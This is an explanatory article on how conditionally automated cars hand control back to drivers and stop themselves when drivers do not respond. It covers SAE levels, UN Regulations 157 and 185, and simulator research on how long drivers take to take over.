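# Takeover requests and minimal risk maneuvers in conditionally automated driving

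## What happens when a self-driving car reaches its limits

In conditionally automated driving, a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself within set limits. The person behind the wheel may look away from the road but must resume driving when the car issues a request. According to *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a US car industry association, several manufacturers have built features of this kind that work only in dense highway traffic.

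A conditionally automated car will eventually meet a situation it was not designed to handle, such as a storm or the end of the motorway. Either the person then takes over or the car stops itself. Both carry risk, because a person who has been reading for twenty minutes does not know what the surrounding traffic is doing, and a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the cars behind it.

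### Levels 2, 3 and 4

Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers, which sorts driving automation into six levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE and the International Organization for Standardization jointly published the 2021 edition of this classification as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, also known as J3016. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole task of driving, including watching the road and reacting to what happens there. Level 5 systems can do this without operating limits, but Level 3 and 4 systems do it only within the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the manufacturer designed them. The term for these limits in standards is "operational design domain".

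The person's role in a takeover depends on the level of automation. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road the whole time. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers these assistance systems, the driver stays responsible throughout. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road and do a non-driving task, such as reading, typing or watching a video. The driver is then the fallback user, the person who must be ready to resume driving on request. At Level 4 the system must reach a safe stopped state without anybody's help, even if the only person on board is asleep on the back seat.

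The SAE levels describe people's roles, regardless of what people do. In SAE's example, a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and then ignores the road still has the role of driver. By the same logic, a fallback user who dozes off at Level 3 remains the fallback user, and the design still depends on that person responding. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers work with the SAE levels, and found a gap between the clarity of the taxonomy and those groups' understanding of it.

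### One handover, step by step

Suppose a car drives itself along a motorway at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) while the driver watches a film. Its sensors detect a blocked lane 240 meters ahead, and the system has no way around it. The system issues a takeover request, which signals the driver to resume control with a sound, a light, a vibration or some combination. SAE calls this signal a "request to intervene". *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, calls it a "transition demand" and requires the car to suspend the film at that moment if it is playing on a built-in display, though a film on the driver's own phone keeps playing.

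SAE expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a takeover request. In SAE's example of a faulty radar sensor, the car slows down during this time. Wintersberger, Green and Riener divide the driver's response into phases in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* The driver first perceives the signal, then suspends the non-driving task both mentally and physically, which takes longer for somebody who is eating or has turned the seat. Once the driver's hands are back on the wheel and feet on the pedals, the paper calls the handover "sufficient", because the driver is physically able to drive. The driver can act at this point, but the handover is "full" only when the driver also understands the scene, including which lanes are free, how fast the car behind is closing in, and why the request came.

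Researchers measure the sequence in the following way.

| Measure | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | The takeover request | The point that the system cannot safely drive past |
| Takeover time | The takeover request | The driver's first deliberate steering or braking |
| Takeover quality | The driver's first deliberate steering or braking | Stable manual control |

The time budget and the takeover time are durations in seconds. Takeover quality is a judgment of how safely and smoothly the driver controls the car after taking over. Researchers infer it from crashes, sideways acceleration, and time to collision, which is the number of seconds before an impact if nobody changes speed or direction. A driver who grabs the wheel and swerves within two seconds, without knowing what is in the next lane, has a short takeover time, so researchers can detect the problem only from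 the quality measures.

Researchers define takeover time differently, so two laboratories could report different times for the same driver. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two definitions of when manual driving starts. Some researchers measure to the first physical sign of re-engagement, such as a hand on the wheel or a button press. Others measure to the first conscious input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down. Liang and colleagues chose the conscious input, partly because earlier experiments had found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into place hardly differs between traffic situations. The thresholds also vary. Wintersberger and colleagues, for example, suggest 5% for the pedal.

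In the example the time budget is 8 seconds, because the car covers 240 meters at 30 meters per second. If the car holds its speed until the driver brakes, the steady braking that stops it just short of the blockage is

a = v / (2 × (B − T))

where v is the speed, B the time budget and T the takeover time. A driver who brakes after 3 seconds needs 3 m/s², a firm but ordinary stop. After 5 seconds the figure is 5 m/s². After 6 seconds it is 7.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop. Regulation 157 classes a collision as imminent once braking of less than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid it, so this driver has about 5 seconds before a handover turns into an emergency. Some drivers will need more than that: the average takeover times that Liang and colleagues cite run from under one second in some studies to almost twenty in others.

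An earlier takeover request would help, but sensors have limited range, and Wintersberger and colleagues note that drivers may ignore a request that comes well before they can see a reason for it.

### When nobody responds

The driver may be asleep, ill or too absorbed to react. If the driver does not respond in time, a car under Regulation 157 must carry out a minimal risk maneuver ("minimum risk manoeuvre" in the regulation), the automatic procedure that stops the car when nobody takes over or the system fails badly. The car may stop in places such as an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its current lane.

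The maneuver aims to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE's taxonomy defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car stopped in a live lane at night can meet this definition, even though another driver could still run into it. Draft UN Regulation 185, on automated driving systems in general, uses "mitigated risk condition" instead, which invites confusion because both terms shorten to MRC. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site on vehicle regulations, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the draft's tables.

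SAE treats the automatic stop differently from the United Nations. At Level 3, it assigns the task of reaching a minimal risk condition to the fallback user. The system may be able to do this alone in some circumstances, such as when the road has a clear shoulder, but not necessarily everywhere within its operating limits. If the fallback user goes too long without responding, a separate vehicle function can brake the car to a controlled stop in its path. SAE calls this function a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as part of the automated driving system. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is necessary.

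Level 3 and Level 4 are closer than their names suggest, because SAE accepts that a Level 4 car may also stop in its own lane. To the driver behind, the two stops look the same. Level 4 adds a guarantee that the system can reach a minimal risk condition in every case. A manufacturer whose Level 3 system could do this would in effect have built a Level 4 system, and the takeover request would only be a convenience for people who want to continue their trip.

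### Planned limits, unplanned limits and faults

How long the driver has to take over depends on why the car is handing over control. Regulation 157 separates planned events, which the system knows about in advance, from unplanned ones. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit on the route, the designer can make the time budget as long as they like, and the car can prepare the driver in stages. Wintersberger and colleagues complained that researchers had paid too little attention to these scheduled handovers, even though a motorway system needs one at the exit on every trip.

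An unplanned event is one that the system does not know about beforehand but that is very likely to happen at some time, such as roadworks, heavy rain, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance, or a load falling from a truck. The amount of warning varies greatly. Rain may get heavier over several minutes, while a falling load leaves only seconds to respond. When a collision is imminent, Regulation 157 provides for the car itself to perform an emergency maneuver, since no driver could look up and respond in time.

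A severe fault can damage the car's ability to keep driving itself until the driver responds. The United Nations distinguishes a severe failure of the automation, such as the loss of an electronic control unit, from a severe failure of the vehicle, such as a loss of electrical power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tire pressure. A single broken sensor counts as severe only if something else also undermines safe operation. Either kind of severe failure can trigger the minimal risk maneuver, but a car without power or brakes may not be able to perform it well. As an example of a remedy, SAE describes a Level 4 car that uses a backup power source to stop.

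All of these cases assume that the system detects its own failure. In a silent failure, the automation fails without issuing a takeover request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation acknowledges a related gap at Level 3, where in rare cases, such as a mechanical failure of the vehicle, the driver must take over although the system may issue no request. In its table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, SAE accordingly expects the fallback user to be receptive to vehicle failures as well as requests. That is reasonable for a burst tire, because the driver feels the car handle badly, but much less so if the software has misread the lane markings and the car is drifting gently out of its lane. A driver absorbed in a film then has no useful time budget, because the budget starts with the request.

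### The ironies of automation

Level 3 automation lets drivers stop watching the road but relies on them when the driving is hardest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known statement of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

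Bainbridge gave two reasons to expect trouble when an operator has to take over from automation in abnormal conditions. First, physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one, at a time when the process needs more skill than usual. Second, an operator who must act at once has only minimal information about what the process is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. For drivers, skill loss is probably a slow problem, since most people still drive part of every trip by hand. But at every takeover the driver lacks a current picture of the traffic and has only seconds to rebuild it.

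The operator's other job is monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This problem is most serious at Level 2, where the driver must watch a system that nearly always works. The United Nations warns in Regulation 171 that drivers supervise less as a system gets better. Level 3 avoids the vigilance problem by removing the duty to watch, but the driver then starts each takeover knowing even less about the road.

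Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for it until the deviation is too large to correct. She argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", with alarms where a rare event needs a quick response. This does not settle who would notice a broken alarm.

None of this proves that people are a poor fallback in general. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors research tends to treat human variability as a liability, even though few of the field's standard solutions would work without that variability. SAE's example of a handover supports this point. A traffic-jam system reaches a crash scene that it cannot handle, the driver steers around it, and the trip continues. If the car had stopped instead, it would have been another stationary vehicle at the scene.

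Bainbridge argued that shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is workable where the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost, and that the process should not be built if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. A car on a motorway does not fit neatly into any of these cases. It can stop, unlike an aircraft in flight, but stopping in moving traffic is complicated and risky, and the driver does not have several minutes to respond.

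## What the rules require of a takeover request and of an automatic stop

Under UN Regulation 157, the car asks the driver to take over, waits at least 10 seconds, and stops itself if the driver does not. The regulation sets conditions for approving new vehicle types, while each country's traffic law governs what drivers may do when the system is on. The regulation covers only roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

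The original version entered into force in January 2021 and limited the system to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' amendment history, *UN R157*, a new version that raised the limit to 130 km/h followed on 4 January 2023. This version, which governments had agreed on in 2022, also added rules for changing lanes, including during the automatic stop.

### When the car must ask

The 2023 version of the United Nations regulation sets different deadlines for takeover requests depending on the cause. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit on the route, the car must issue the request early enough that it could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. It must issue the request immediately if it detects an unplanned event or a failure that keeps it from meeting the regulation.

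The driver's actions can also trigger a takeover request. The car must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. Pressing a pedal or switching on the indicator has the same effect, provided the input is strong enough to rule out an accidental touch.

The takeover request must include a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. It must also show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Within 4 seconds, the car must escalate the warning and add something the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a brief jerk of the brakes. The warning must stay at that level until the request ends. At 130 km/h, the car covers 144 meters in those 4 seconds. The system keeps driving throughout the request. It may slow down but may not normally stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something blocks its path.

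### How far the car travels before it stops

If the driver does not respond, the minimal risk maneuver may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. The car should then aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², although it may briefly exceed this to get the driver's attention. If it starts at the earliest permitted moment and brakes at the full 4 m/s², the distance from the request to standstill is

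d = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)

where v is the speed in meters per second and d is in meters. The time is 10 + v/4 seconds.

| Speed | Distance in the first 10 s | Braking distance | Braking time | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 4.2 s | 201 m | 14.2 s |
| 108 km/h | 300 m | 113 m | 7.5 s | 413 m | 17.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 9.0 s | 524 m | 19.0 s |

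At 130 km/h, a car has to issue its request at least 524 meters before a planned exit. If the manufacturer prefers gentler braking, at 2 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 326 meters and the request has to come 687 meters before the exit.

The 10 seconds are a minimum wait before the automatic stop, and the driver may have less time than that before the car reaches a hazard. The car in the earlier example, traveling at 108 km/h with a blocked lane 240 meters ahead, would need 413 meters to stop if it waited 10 seconds and then braked at 4 m/s². To stop in time at that deceleration, it must start braking within about 4.3 seconds of the request. Another clause covers this case by requiring the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, up to its maximum operating speed.

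A car that held its speed until the driver braked would therefore break the regulation. A car that complies should stop behind the blockage even if the driver responds too slowly, provided that its sensors detect the blockage. The same logic applied at lower speeds under the original version, in which the United Nations required a sensor range of at least 46 meters. At 60 km/h a car covers 46 meters in 2.8 seconds, which is too little time for many drivers to respond, but it needs only 35 meters to stop when braking at 4 m/s².

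Whether 10 seconds is enough for a safe handover depends on how quickly drivers respond, which researchers have measured mostly in simulators.

### Checking that the driver is available

The car must monitor the driver continuously so that it does not rely on a driver who cannot respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The signs can include blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, or the use of a control that only the driver can operate. When the car no longer has two such signs, it must warn the driver at once. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without an appropriate reaction, the car must issue a takeover request.

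Suppose a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h just after the car has registered both signs, and the manufacturer uses each of these intervals in full. The car may take 30 seconds to conclude that the driver is unavailable, then warn the driver for 15 seconds, request a takeover for 10 seconds and brake for 9 seconds. It stops 64 seconds and about 2.1 km after the driver lost consciousness. The system drives normally for most of that distance, so the delay is dangerous mainly if a fault or a situation it cannot handle occurs during that time. Manufacturers may use shorter intervals, and a camera that detects closed eyes could trigger the warning much sooner.

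A driver can pass the check without knowing anything about the traffic. Someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves, so they count as available.

### What counts as taking over

The driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control, which must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. The car must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering at that moment. The driver can also take over by steering with enough force for long enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The force and duration needed to override the steering must depend partly on the driver's attentiveness, presumably so that a driver who is looking elsewhere cannot take over with a slight tug.

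During a takeover request or a minimal risk maneuver, the system may also switch off if it detects that the driver has taken hold of the wheel in response and is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly toward the driving task.

This is a weak test of whether the driver understands the scene, because somebody can look straight ahead without having noticed the truck in the next lane. The clause on braking with a hand on the wheel does not mention attentiveness, so a startled driver who grabs the wheel and brakes hard can take over without passing even this test. The regulation offers some protection, since it lets the car weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

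After the takeover, the car must not switch automatically to an assistance system that continuously steers or controls the speed. It may gradually withdraw a corrective steering aid while the driver gets used to steering again, and emergency braking stays on. Apart from these aids, the driver gets the whole task back at once.

### Where and how the car stops

The minimal risk maneuver must end in the stopping place that reduces risk the most, given the traffic, weather and any faults. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the maneuver. It may change lanes only where doing so can be expected to minimize the risk. Otherwise it stops in its current lane, so it will not always reach the hard shoulder.

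The car normally may not start a lane change in the first 3 seconds of the maneuver. It may do so earlier if, for example, the hard shoulder is about to end or the lane change would be no more critical than an ordinary one. The delay gives drivers behind some time to notice the hazard lights, but a car that brakes at 4 m/s² throughout those 3 seconds slows from 130 to about 87 km/h before it starts to move across. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to make the car slow more gently on a busy motorway, and the regulation requires the system to adapt its speed to the target lane where appropriate.

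United Nations rules allow a lane change during an automatic stop to disturb other traffic more than an ordinary lane change. Where traffic law sets no specific rule, the car should avoid forcing an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² normally. When the car moves toward a slower lane or the hard shoulder, the gap to the vehicle approaching from behind may shrink to the distance the car covers in half a second, instead of a full second. At 80 km/h, that is 11 meters instead of 22. The car must also allow for vehicles beyond the range of its rear sensors. For a regular lane, it must assume one is approaching from the edge of that range at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

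The hazard lights come on when the minimal risk maneuver starts. During a lane change the car replaces them with the indicator, then switches them back on. The driver can still take over at any point. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

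### Severe faults

After a severe failure of the automation or the vehicle, the minimal risk maneuver may begin immediately, and the car may brake harder than 4 m/s². The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures lead to an immediate stop. The system must still aim to allow a safe handover, even if it can no longer meet the other requirements.

The exception makes sense for a car that is losing electrical power and may lose the ability to steer within 10 seconds. But it removes the driver's guaranteed warning time when the car is likely to be hardest to control. It is therefore important how broadly a manufacturer defines the failures on its list, which the authorities examine during approval.

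### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

Regulation 157 covers one function on one type of road. At its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two texts that cover automated driving in general, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheeled vehicles, among others. There are two parallel texts because each belongs to a different treaty. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognize each other's approvals, while the global regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

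Regulation 185 was not yet in force in November 2026. The United Nations opened a six-month objection period with its notice of 30 July, and the period runs to 30 January 2027. Unless enough countries object, the regulation will enter into force on the date of its adoption. It will not apply in countries that object or that give notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date.

The global regulation does not bind manufacturers directly, because each country has to put it into its own law. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, partly to inform possible domestic action. China told the UN's working party on automated vehicles in January that its national rules would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

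Regulation 157 prescribes many specific numbers. The newer texts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring once the cars are on the road. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained this change in March 2026, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine the safety management system, which has to cover the system's whole life cycle. This approach suits technology that differs between manufacturers, but it makes it harder for an outsider to work out how a particular car will behave. The newer texts still include some specific numbers. A May amendment to the global regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in an annex table on falling back to a mitigated risk condition.

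The texts divide automated driving features into ADSF-1, which needs a fallback user, and ADSF-2, which does not. This roughly matches the distinction between SAE Levels 3 and 4.

Before an ADSF-1 hands over control, it must check that the user is "suitably engaged". In the June text, this includes checking that the user is looking at an area relevant to the driving task and, according to later proposals summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), touching the steering wheel. This check is similar to the test in Regulation 157 and has the same weakness.

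A draft passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the requirements establish when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the draft, the car is expected to be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and its hazard lights could also be on. It could stop in its current lane, on the shoulder, somewhere off the highway, or in the nearest parking spot. The guidance helps authorities and manufacturers interpret the rules but creates no new obligations.

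Experts disagreed over whether the two classes should meet the same standard when they stop. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to amend the draft guidance, rejected a lower standard for an ADSF-2 and argued that both classes must, after leaving their operating limits, aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. Four days later, another paper recommended dropping a related explanation from the guidance because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the group had not fully explored how the two classes would differ.

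In July 2026 the drafters removed wording about the chosen stopping place from their guidance on failures to reach a mitigated risk condition. They put off addressing cases where a car stops successfully but in a place that contributes to a collision before the car moves again.

### Changes proposed in September and October 2026

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) submitted eight proposals to change the new texts, along with a paper explaining them. Most of the proposals concern the handover from an automated system to a person. Several would add explicit duties that Regulation 157 already contains in some form.

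| Subject | Regulation 157 | Proposal for Regulation 185 and the global regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating the warning | Within 4 seconds | When the user is not re-engaging within an expected time |
| Non-driving tasks | The car suspends those on built-in displays | The car suspends those that it provides or enables only because the automation is on |
| Transfer of control | The system switches off after a valid takeover | The system reduces its control gradually, and may increase it again if the car becomes unsafe |
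| No adequate response | The automatic stop starts after at least 10 seconds | The car ends the handover and falls back to a mitigated risk condition when the available time runs out |

The gradual transfer would be the largest change from Regulation 157. If a driver had both hands on the wheel but steered badly in the first few seconds, the car could take back full control. However, the driver and the system would both influence the car during the transfer, and a driver who did not know how much control the system still had could easily steer too much or too little. The proposal requires the system to keep the car safe until the transfer is complete. The manufacturer would have to show that its design avoids this confusion about control.

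Another proposal would tighten the readiness check by requiring the user to be physically positioned to operate the controls, instead of merely touching the wheel, and to have responded appropriately to the transfer. The user's gaze could move between several relevant areas, as it does in normal driving. A driver about to change lanes, for example, should be looking at the mirrors. The required response comes closer than the existing checks to testing whether the driver can control the car, though its value depends on what counts as appropriate.

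The group also wants an ADSF-1 to skip the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a safe transition, to avoid giving control to an unprepared driver. Advance notice of a handover would not count as the start of the procedure, so the car could prepare the driver early.

Canada separately proposed replacing "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. The United Kingdom submitted a list of open questions about how to define the stopped state and assess its risk, whether the feature should switch off afterwards, and what the car must record and report. Regulation 157 has a simple answer on switching off because somebody in the car can start it again, but that answer does not work for an ADSF-2 vehicle with nobody inside. In another paper, the UK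 pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

All of these are proposals. The drafting group met in Sydney from 6 to 9 October to plan its next phase, but by early November GlobalAutoRegs listed no decision on any of the proposals. The successor group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its draft mandate requires it to decide by consensus and deliver draft amendments by January 2029.

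## Simulator studies of how long drivers take to resume control

In a driving simulator, most people start to steer or brake within 2 to 4 seconds of an urgent takeover request. When the request is not urgent, some take more than 20 seconds. Regulation 157 allows 10 seconds before the automatic stop. Whether that is enough depends on the situation and on how slow a driver the designer wants to accommodate.

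### The standard experiment

Researchers mostly use simulators because they cannot ethically send a distracted driver toward a real obstacle. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies and found no single protocol, but the experiments have much in common. Participants first practice for a few minutes, usually including switching between manual and automated driving. The automation then drives while they do a non-driving task, most often a game. Most researchers who set a task make it compulsory so that everybody is equally distracted, and some encourage participants to score points or answer as many emails as possible. Eventually the automation meets a situation it cannot handle, such as a crashed car in the lane, and the simulator records the driver's first steering or braking after the takeover request.

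If the experiment includes no takeover request, timing starts when the danger becomes visible. A study of silent failures therefore measures something different from a study of takeover requests, although both may report a "takeover time".

The experimental setup affects the result. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no non-driving task.

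### Budgets of five and seven seconds

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) ran one of the most influential experiments, reported in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* They wanted to know how early a car must alert a driver who is paying no attention. Their 32 participants, BMW employees with an average age of 27.6, sat in a full car body on a moving platform. The automation drove at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told participants that it was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a takeover request.

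Participants worked on a visual search task, either on a tablet in their hands or on a screen in the center console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident in the right lane. At the same moment, their car sounded a tone and showed an icon. Half of the participants had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles and half had 7 seconds, or 167 and 233 meters at 120 km/h. The middle lane was empty, so they could change lanes or brake.

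Gold and colleagues timed the first deliberate input, using the thresholds of 2 degrees and 10% that many later studies adopted. They left out four participants who had noticed the accident. The times below are averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| First deliberate input | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| Steering | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |

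Drivers with more time responded later. According to Liang and colleagues' figures for this experiment, drivers made their first input after an average of 2.10 seconds with the 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with the 7-second budget. They therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting and had 1.2 left for the maneuver. For a driver who only brakes, the formula from the earlier example gives a required deceleration of 5.7 m/s² with the shorter budget and 4.1 m/s² with the longer one.

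A comparison group drove the same route by hand, without a warning tone. Those who had 5 seconds responded after 1.23 seconds on average, excluding one driver who moved before the accident came into view. This average is rough because it covers only four people, but it suggests that automation and distraction together delayed the other drivers by almost a second. Even with 7 seconds, drivers who took over from the automation maneuvered more harshly than those who had driven by hand throughout.

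A time budget of 7 seconds has since become common in experiments with distracted drivers. It rests on narrow evidence from 13 young employees of a car manufacturer, each of whom faced one accident with a free lane beside them. Gold and colleagues did not present 7 seconds as safe.

### Requests without urgency

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied handovers without time pressure, such as those before a planned motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 participants read a newspaper in one scenario and monitored the automation in the other, and they resumed or gave up control when the car prompted them. According to Claims Journal (2017), the participants were aged 20 to 52 and the simulated speed was 70 mph (113 km/h).

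Drivers in a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The researchers measured the whole transition to manual control, which may include more than the first steering or braking. Drivers took longer, and their times varied more, when they were reading. Overall, their times were substantially longer than those in the earlier literature.

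The slowest participant took 25.7 seconds to resume control, during which a car at 113 km/h covers about 800 meters. Under Regulation 157, the car could begin its automatic stop after 10 seconds and, braking at 4 m/s², come to rest after about 18, almost eight seconds before this participant took over. The regulation's escalating warning would probably have prompted a faster response. But the result shows that a healthy, awake driver can miss the 10-second mark simply because there seems to be no reason to rush.

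Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should accommodate the range of drivers instead of the average, which costs little when the exit is planned.

### Age, conversation and traffic

Körber, Gold and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control*, studied urgent takeovers while varying age, conversation and traffic. They compared 36 drivers aged 28 or younger with 36 aged 60 or older. Half of each group conversed by playing Twenty Questions while the automation drove at 120 km/h. All drivers then faced an obstacle in their lane at three levels of traffic, with a time budget of 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times.

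| Group | Low traffic | Medium traffic | High traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no task | 2.58 s | 3.32 s | 3.52 s |
| Younger, conversation | 2.76 s | 3.70 s | 3.66 s |
| Older, no task | 2.41 s | 3.41 s | 3.41 s |
| Older, conversation | 2.62 s | 3.25 s | 3.56 s |

Traffic had by far the largest effect on takeover time. Averaged over the four groups, it rose from 2.59 seconds in low traffic to 3.42 in medium and 3.54 in high traffic. The conversation added only about 0.15 seconds, perhaps because it left drivers' eyes and hands free.

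The older drivers were on average about 0.15 seconds faster than the younger ones, a gap too small to count as a difference between the groups. However, the older drivers braked more often and harder.

Other experiments found that age matters. In *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, a simulator study with 76 drivers, older drivers took longer to respond and make decisions, although 20 seconds was enough for participants to take over. Liang and colleagues also cite an experiment without urgency in which older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger people 3.61. If slower reflexes were the main cause, the gap should be at least as clear in an emergency, where Körber and colleagues found none. Older drivers may instead use spare time to look around more carefully. They may also need longer to put away a book than to end a conversation.

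### What 129 studies show together

Individual experiments of this size cannot establish how much each factor matters. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) therefore combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover times in the studies' 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

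The two ends of the range come from very different tasks. In one of the fastest experiments, participants had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues analyzed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as the same takeover with and without a handheld device. Because everything else stays the same, the difference shows a causal effect, but only 4 to 17 studies were available for each comparison. Second, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with all 520 averages. This uses much more data but can mislead, because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others. Third, they fitted a statistical model to the same averages. It estimated the effects of several factors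 together and allowed for takeovers being generally faster or slower in some studies than in others.

The model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time. For an urgent request with a sound, in a Level 3 car whose driver is doing a visual task without holding a device, it gives

ln(T) = 1.062 + 0.285 − 0.213 + 0.098 − 0.466 = 0.766

where the terms after the first stand for the automation level, the sound, the visual task and the urgency. T is therefore 2.15 seconds. The table compares the model's estimates for this baseline with the differences inside studies.

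| Change | Average difference inside studies | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | — |
| Sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s | — |
| Vibration in addition to a sound | — | −0.35 s |
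| Other traffic | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |

The effects in the two columns have the same direction but often differ in size. One reason is that effects in the model multiply. Holding a device makes any takeover about 26% longer, which adds 0.56 seconds to an urgent takeover of 2.15 seconds but 0.89 seconds to a calm one of 3.43 seconds. If other road users also complicate that calm takeover, the model's average rises to 5.2 seconds. The large within-study figures for sounds and vibrations are also based on five or fewer studies each.

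Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time available, partly because they are less motivated to hurry. They use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a longer takeover is not necessarily worse. Zhang and colleagues concluded that designers should not aim for short takeover times for their own sake.

A handheld device differs from a fixed screen because the driver has to put it down before taking control. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between a handheld tablet and a fixed screen, but their analysis included only 28 drivers and could easily have missed one. Zhang and colleagues recommended banning handheld tasks where urgent takeovers are possible and suggested a mounted display as a safer option. Regulation 157 only partly follows this reasoning, because it does not cover handheld phones, which probably delay drivers more than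 built-in displays do.

Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions, their averages include many drivers who had just practiced. A driver who has owned a car for six months without receiving an urgent request may respond more like a first-time participant, or even more slowly.

### Does traffic slow drivers down?

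Körber's experiment and the meta-analysis both indicate that traffic slows takeovers. In the experiment, takeover times were 37% longer in high traffic than in low traffic. However, a systematic review of 51 studies on Levels 2 and 3 associates each step from free-flowing to heavy traffic with takeover times 10.8% shorter, and suggests that drivers are more attentive when the road is busy.

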